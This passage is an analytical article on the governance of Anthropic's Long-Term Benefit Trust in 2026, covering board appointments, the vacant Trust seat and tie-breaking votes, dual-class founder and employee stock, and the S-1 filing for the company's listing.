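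The critic in the same exchange proposed ways to supply the missing knowledge without changing the directors. Anthropic or the trustees could assign an alignment scientist, preferably one with no shares, to report to the Trust, and Anthropic would be unable to dismiss that person. The Trust could hire staff, and at least one trustee could work full time. The trustees could also choose a new director before telling management the candidates' names. The critic was unsure about this last idea, partly because the trustees would lose the opinion of the people who would have to work with the new director. The other proposals would cost little by Anthropic's standards, and would help Hastings as much as they would help a director with no technical training.

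In January 2026, Shah credited the Trust with appointing directors, including Kreps and Hastings, who had "strengthened Anthropic's governance". Anthropic published his remark when Cuéllar became a trustee. Shah was judging his own choices, and he did not mention any decision that either man had changed.

### Research on chief executives as directors

Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2010), in *Why do firms appoint CEOs as outside directors?*, compared chief executives who joined other companies' boards with other outside directors. They found that chief executives tend to join large, established companies that are near their own and follow similar financial policies. A company's share price rose more when it appointed its first outside chief executive than when it appointed another kind of outside director. These appointments had no detectable effect on the company's later operating performance,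 its major decisions or its own chief executive's pay, except that performance fell after appointments that left two chief executives sitting on each other's boards.

The economists explained the rise in the share price as certification. A chief executive has a reputation to lose and little spare time, so investors take the decision to join a board as a sign that the company is sound. This explanation fits the LessWrong commenter's guess that Hastings would reassure investors. It also suggests that a company can benefit in this way even if the new director does nothing on the board.

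The findings on pay and performance give less support to either side. The study found no sign that chief executives on boards approved higher pay, which one might expect if they went easy on one another. It also did not find that they made companies better run. Their effect is hard to isolate because they choose companies that already resemble their own.

The study applies only partly to Anthropic. It concerns sitting chief executives, as Kreps was when the Trust chose him and as Narasimhan would be, but Hastings had stepped down as Netflix's chief executive more than two years before he joined. Stockholders elected the directors in the study, and no separate body with a public mission could dismiss them. The economists also measured financial results. A director who persuaded a board to hold back a dangerous model might well reduce profits and so look like a failure by those measures.

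## The Trust's majority, the vacant seat and the planned listing, 2026

Directors chosen by the Trust made up most of Anthropic's board from April 14, 2026, when the company announced Vas Narasimhan's appointment, until May 22, when Jay Kreps stepped down. Anthropic then prepared to sell shares to the public with one of the Trust's four seats empty.

### Liddell, Narasimhan and the fourth seat

Chris Liddell joined the board on February 13. He had been chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, and deputy chief of staff in the White House during Donald Trump's first term. When Anthropic announced his appointment, Liddell said his career had taught him that "the governance of transformative technologies matters as much as the technologies themselves". This view is close to the thinking behind the Trust.

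Narasimhan is a doctor who worked on HIV, malaria and tuberculosis programmes before he rose to run Novartis. He has also chaired the American drug industry's trade association and remains on its board. His work resembles Anthropic's in that drug companies test a product in stages and abandon it if a trial reveals serious harm. But a regulator outside the company decides whether a drug goes on sale, while Anthropic mostly decides for itself when a model is safe enough to release. Narasimhan is used to preparing evidence for sceptical regulators, and as an Anthropic director he helps judge the evidence himself.

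The majority Anthropic announced with his arrival required four Trust-appointed directors. The company had credited the Trust with appointing only three, Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan, so readers had to work out who the fourth was. Kingston first thought it was Liddell. After an exchange with Zach Stein-Perlman, he decided the company was more likely counting Daniela Amodei, whose seat the Trust had once expected to take over. But loops put both Amodeis in the two seats elected by common stockholders and Yasmin Razavi in the one elected by preferred stockholders, which meant Liddell had to be the fourth Trust appointee.

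The timing suggests that Liddell, rather than Amodei, holds a Trust seat. The Trust had the right to three of five seats when it appointed Hastings in May 2025. If Amodei had already held the third, the Trust would have had its majority then, and Anthropic probably wouldn't have waited eleven months to announce it. This is still an inference, because Anthropic states on the cover of the S-1 that the Trust has a majority of the board's authorised seats but doesn't name the people in them. If Amodei did hold a Trust seat, the trustees could remove the company's president from the board, and Hastings and Narasimhan would be the only remaining outsiders chosen by the Trust.

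### Kreps's resignation and the tied board

Kreps announced on LinkedIn that he had stepped down after two years. loops presumed that he had a conflict of interest but offered no evidence. The guess is reasonable because Confluent and Anthropic both sell software to businesses, but he could equally have wanted more time for other things.

His departure left six directors, three on each side by loops's count. The chief executive can break ties only while he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter.

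If the managers asked the board to approve a release, and the three Trust-appointed directors opposed it while the other three supported it, Dario Amodei would break the tie and the release would go ahead. On most boards, a tie would defeat the proposal. A seventh director on the Trust's side would also have stopped the release, by four votes to three. While the seat is vacant, the Trust's appointees therefore cannot pass or block a proposal without another director's vote. They would be in a stronger position in a vote on whether to dismiss Amodei, because his conflict of interest would prevent him from breaking a tie. If he had to sit out the vote, they would win by three to two.

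Boards seldom divide so neatly, and Razavi or either of the Amodeis might well side with the Trust's appointees over a real danger, but the Trust exists for the rare case in which none of them would. The trustees could have ended the problem at any time by electing someone. On October 7 loops wrote that they "should really get on filling that vacant seat". Anthropic's *Announcements* from October 26, when the S-1 was filed, to November 10 include new models, a science programme and the start of the investor roadshow, but no new director. By November 10 the seat had been empty for more than five months.

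The vacancy does not make the S-1 inaccurate, because Anthropic promises the Trust a majority of "authorized" directors, which counts board seats whether filled or vacant. But an investor who read only the cover could easily think that the Trust's appointees outnumbered the other directors.

### New trustees

The trustees did fill vacancies among themselves during those months. On July 9 Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke had joined them. He led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis and later won a Nobel Prize for research on banks and financial crises. Daniela Amodei expected him to help the company anticipate AI's effects on workforces and economies. Christopher Stubbs followed in October. He was on one of the teams that discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and Amodei praised him for following the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing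 wisdom of the field", as Kahn reported.

Richard Fontaine joined the Trust in 2025. He runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and once advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy. Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, two of the original trustees, had left by the autumn of 2026. Of the trustees who elected Kreps, only Neil Buddy Shah remained.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar served the shortest time as a trustee, from January to August 2026. He was in office when the Trust elected Narasimhan and, if loops is right about that seat, Liddell. In August he took a job in the management that those directors supervise. He may not have been considering the job in the spring, but a trustee who might want to work for the company has a reason to avoid choosing directors its managers would dislike. Evidently no waiting period applied to him. Governments often make departing officials wait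 a year or more before they join a company they have regulated. A similar rule for trustees would have few drawbacks for Anthropic, though it might make trustees harder to recruit.

Stubbs had been senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, and had helped its members get access to leading models, including Claude. According to the Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026), the news that he was a trustee came less than three weeks after the announcement that he was giving up that role. His tie to Anthropic is much weaker than Cuéllar's. Someone who has arranged for a university to use several companies' products owes none of them a favour, and he may have learned something about their faults.

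### The directors in the S-1

The S-1, which Anthropic made public on October 26, contained the fullest account yet of what the Trust's appointees do on the board. Hastings is the lead independent director, according to a Reuters report published by KSL. Companies usually appoint one when the chair is not independent, so that someone outside management can lead the outside directors and speak for them. Anthropic's chair is Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister. Hastings would have to organise the outside directors if they came into conflict with the Amodeis.

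Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Both are probably Trust appointees, which would put the Trust's side in charge of the board's preparatory work on safety. A committee's influence usually comes from seeing evidence earlier and in more detail than the rest of the board, and from being able to ask managers for more. Narasimhan has done this kind of work with clinical data, and Liddell, a former chief financial officer, knows how to question an optimistic forecast. Hastings, who did study AI, is not on the committee.

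Nasdaq treats a company as "controlled" when one holder has more than half of the votes for its directors, and it exempts such companies from some of its rules. Anthropic qualifies because the Trust has the right to elect most of the board. The exemption lets Daniela Amodei, a member of management, sit on the nominating committee, which would otherwise have to consist of independent directors. This is an odd result of a power created to be independent of management. The harm may be small, because the trustees don't need the committee's permission to elect their own directors. Her influence should therefore fall mainly on the stockholders' three seats, though it would be larger if the trustees relied on the committee to suggest names.

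The S-1's 33 exhibits include contracts on directors' pay and on indemnifying people against legal claims, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The form of the pay matters more than the amount, because a cash fee is worth the same whatever the board decides about a model, while shares lose value if delaying a model disappoints investors.

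Business ties are the more likely source of trouble for Narasimhan. He still runs Novartis, and Anthropic counts healthcare and the life sciences among the areas where it expects AI to do the most good. The prospectus includes a case study of Lilly, one of Novartis's rivals. Since Anthropic supplies AI to drug companies, he may have to leave the room when the board discusses some customers or products. If he did so while the seventh seat was empty, the Trust's side would have only two votes.

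### The founders' vote

Under the S-1, Anthropic's seven co-founders control the three board seats that stockholders elect. A company they own together receives a single share of a new class, Class F, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of every director except the Trust's. The public buys Class A shares, which have one vote each, and Anthropic warns these buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have almost no voting rights.

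The founders' share of the votes is far larger than their share of the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into a charitable fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. Each founder therefore owns about 1.4 per cent, and the seven together own about a tenth. All seven have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holdings, but this would not reduce the Class F vote.

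If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the public's, so outside investors would decide the outcome. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board will then split into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, which makes a company slower to take over. The Trust's Class T stock has no expiry date. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and that the Trust will run it afterwards.

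This kind of founder control is common. According to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, quoted by Lichtenberg, 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic is unusual because a second body, which the founders do not elect, has the right to choose most of the board.

### Overruling the Trust

The founders cannot use their 50.1 per cent to elect or remove a Trust-appointed director. But Mowshowitz also concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

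This threat differs from the one critics raised in 2024, when they feared that a supermajority of stockholders could rewrite the Trust's powers. In the charter as it stood in September 2026, loops found no way for other shareholders to override the Trust. They could convert the Trust's stock into ordinary shares only if the trustees agreed. Any means of dismantling the Trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic published only with the S-1, more than three years after announcing the Trust.

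The employees vote through another new class of stock, Class E, which goes to staff other than the founders. It has no economic value and carries votes only on "certain limited matters", presumably including this one. Rijo found in the exhibits that employees who go to work for a competitor lose the stock.

The change takes the power to overrule the trustees away from investors and gives it to people who work at Anthropic. A photograph caption in Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) shows that all seven founders work there, including the Amodeis and the heads of computing, science and interpretability research. If the trustees ever used their directors to stop a release, they would be opposing the people who could overrule them. The outcome would then depend largely on the staff. Many of them joined Anthropic because they worry about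 AI, and a founder who wanted to override the Trust would have to persuade them openly. But employees often own shares, and at OpenAI in 2023 most of the staff sided with the chief executive against the board. The need for staff consent is a real obstacle to the founders, but it would be weakest when the founders were popular and the trustees' objection was technical or secret.

### Protection from investors

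The argument for the whole structure is that it protects Anthropic's mission from people who care only about returns. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported in August that the extra votes were meant to insulate the founders from outside shareholders. In the S-1, Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It has also provided that if the Trust's stock passes to someone who does not share that mission, directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit.

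This is about as strong a protection against shareholders' votes as a company could create. No investor can elect a director, and a hostile buyer of every Class A share would still hold less than half of the votes. Kahn mentions critics who object that public shareholders will have little say over the company's direction. That is true, and Anthropic intended it. Those shareholders knew the terms and still bought eagerly. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, and trading began on November 19 with the company worth about $1.5 trillion.

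Investors have other kinds of influence, however. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the published contract. Google has no vote, but a board that held back a profitable model might put some of that money at risk. Anthropic could probably survive the loss, since Mowshowitz estimated that it had $131 billion in hand before the listing. But he also put its commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion, which it can meet only if its sales keep growing. He noted that the company claims it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. Directors who believe this will find it hard to vote for a long delay, regardless of who elected them.

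### The appointees' record on safety

The clearest safety decisions involving the Trust's appointees concern the Responsible Scaling Policy. The board had to approve changes to the policy's second version, so the February 2026 rewrite presumably went to Kreps and Hastings, and perhaps to Liddell, who joined that month. Companies rarely publish how their directors vote, and nobody outside the boardroom can tell whether any of the three asked for changes.

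Version 3.2, which expanded the Trust's role, took effect on April 29, during the thirty-eight days when the Trust's appointees were a majority of the board. The appointees may not have been responsible for the change, since Narasimhan had been a director for only two weeks and a change of this kind takes time to prepare. Managers may have proposed it, or the trustees may have asked for it directly.

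In its *2026 Public Benefit Report*, Anthropic assesses its own progress, beginning with whether "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". The contents list commentary by the trustees but no separate statement by the directors. Boards normally speak through the company, but this leaves the directors, who hold the votes, less visible than the trustees who chose them.

The listing should make it easier to learn whether a director resigned over a disagreement with the company. A public company in the United States must report a director's resignation within four business days. If the director left because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices, it must also describe the disagreement. Kreps resigned six months before that rule would have applied to him.
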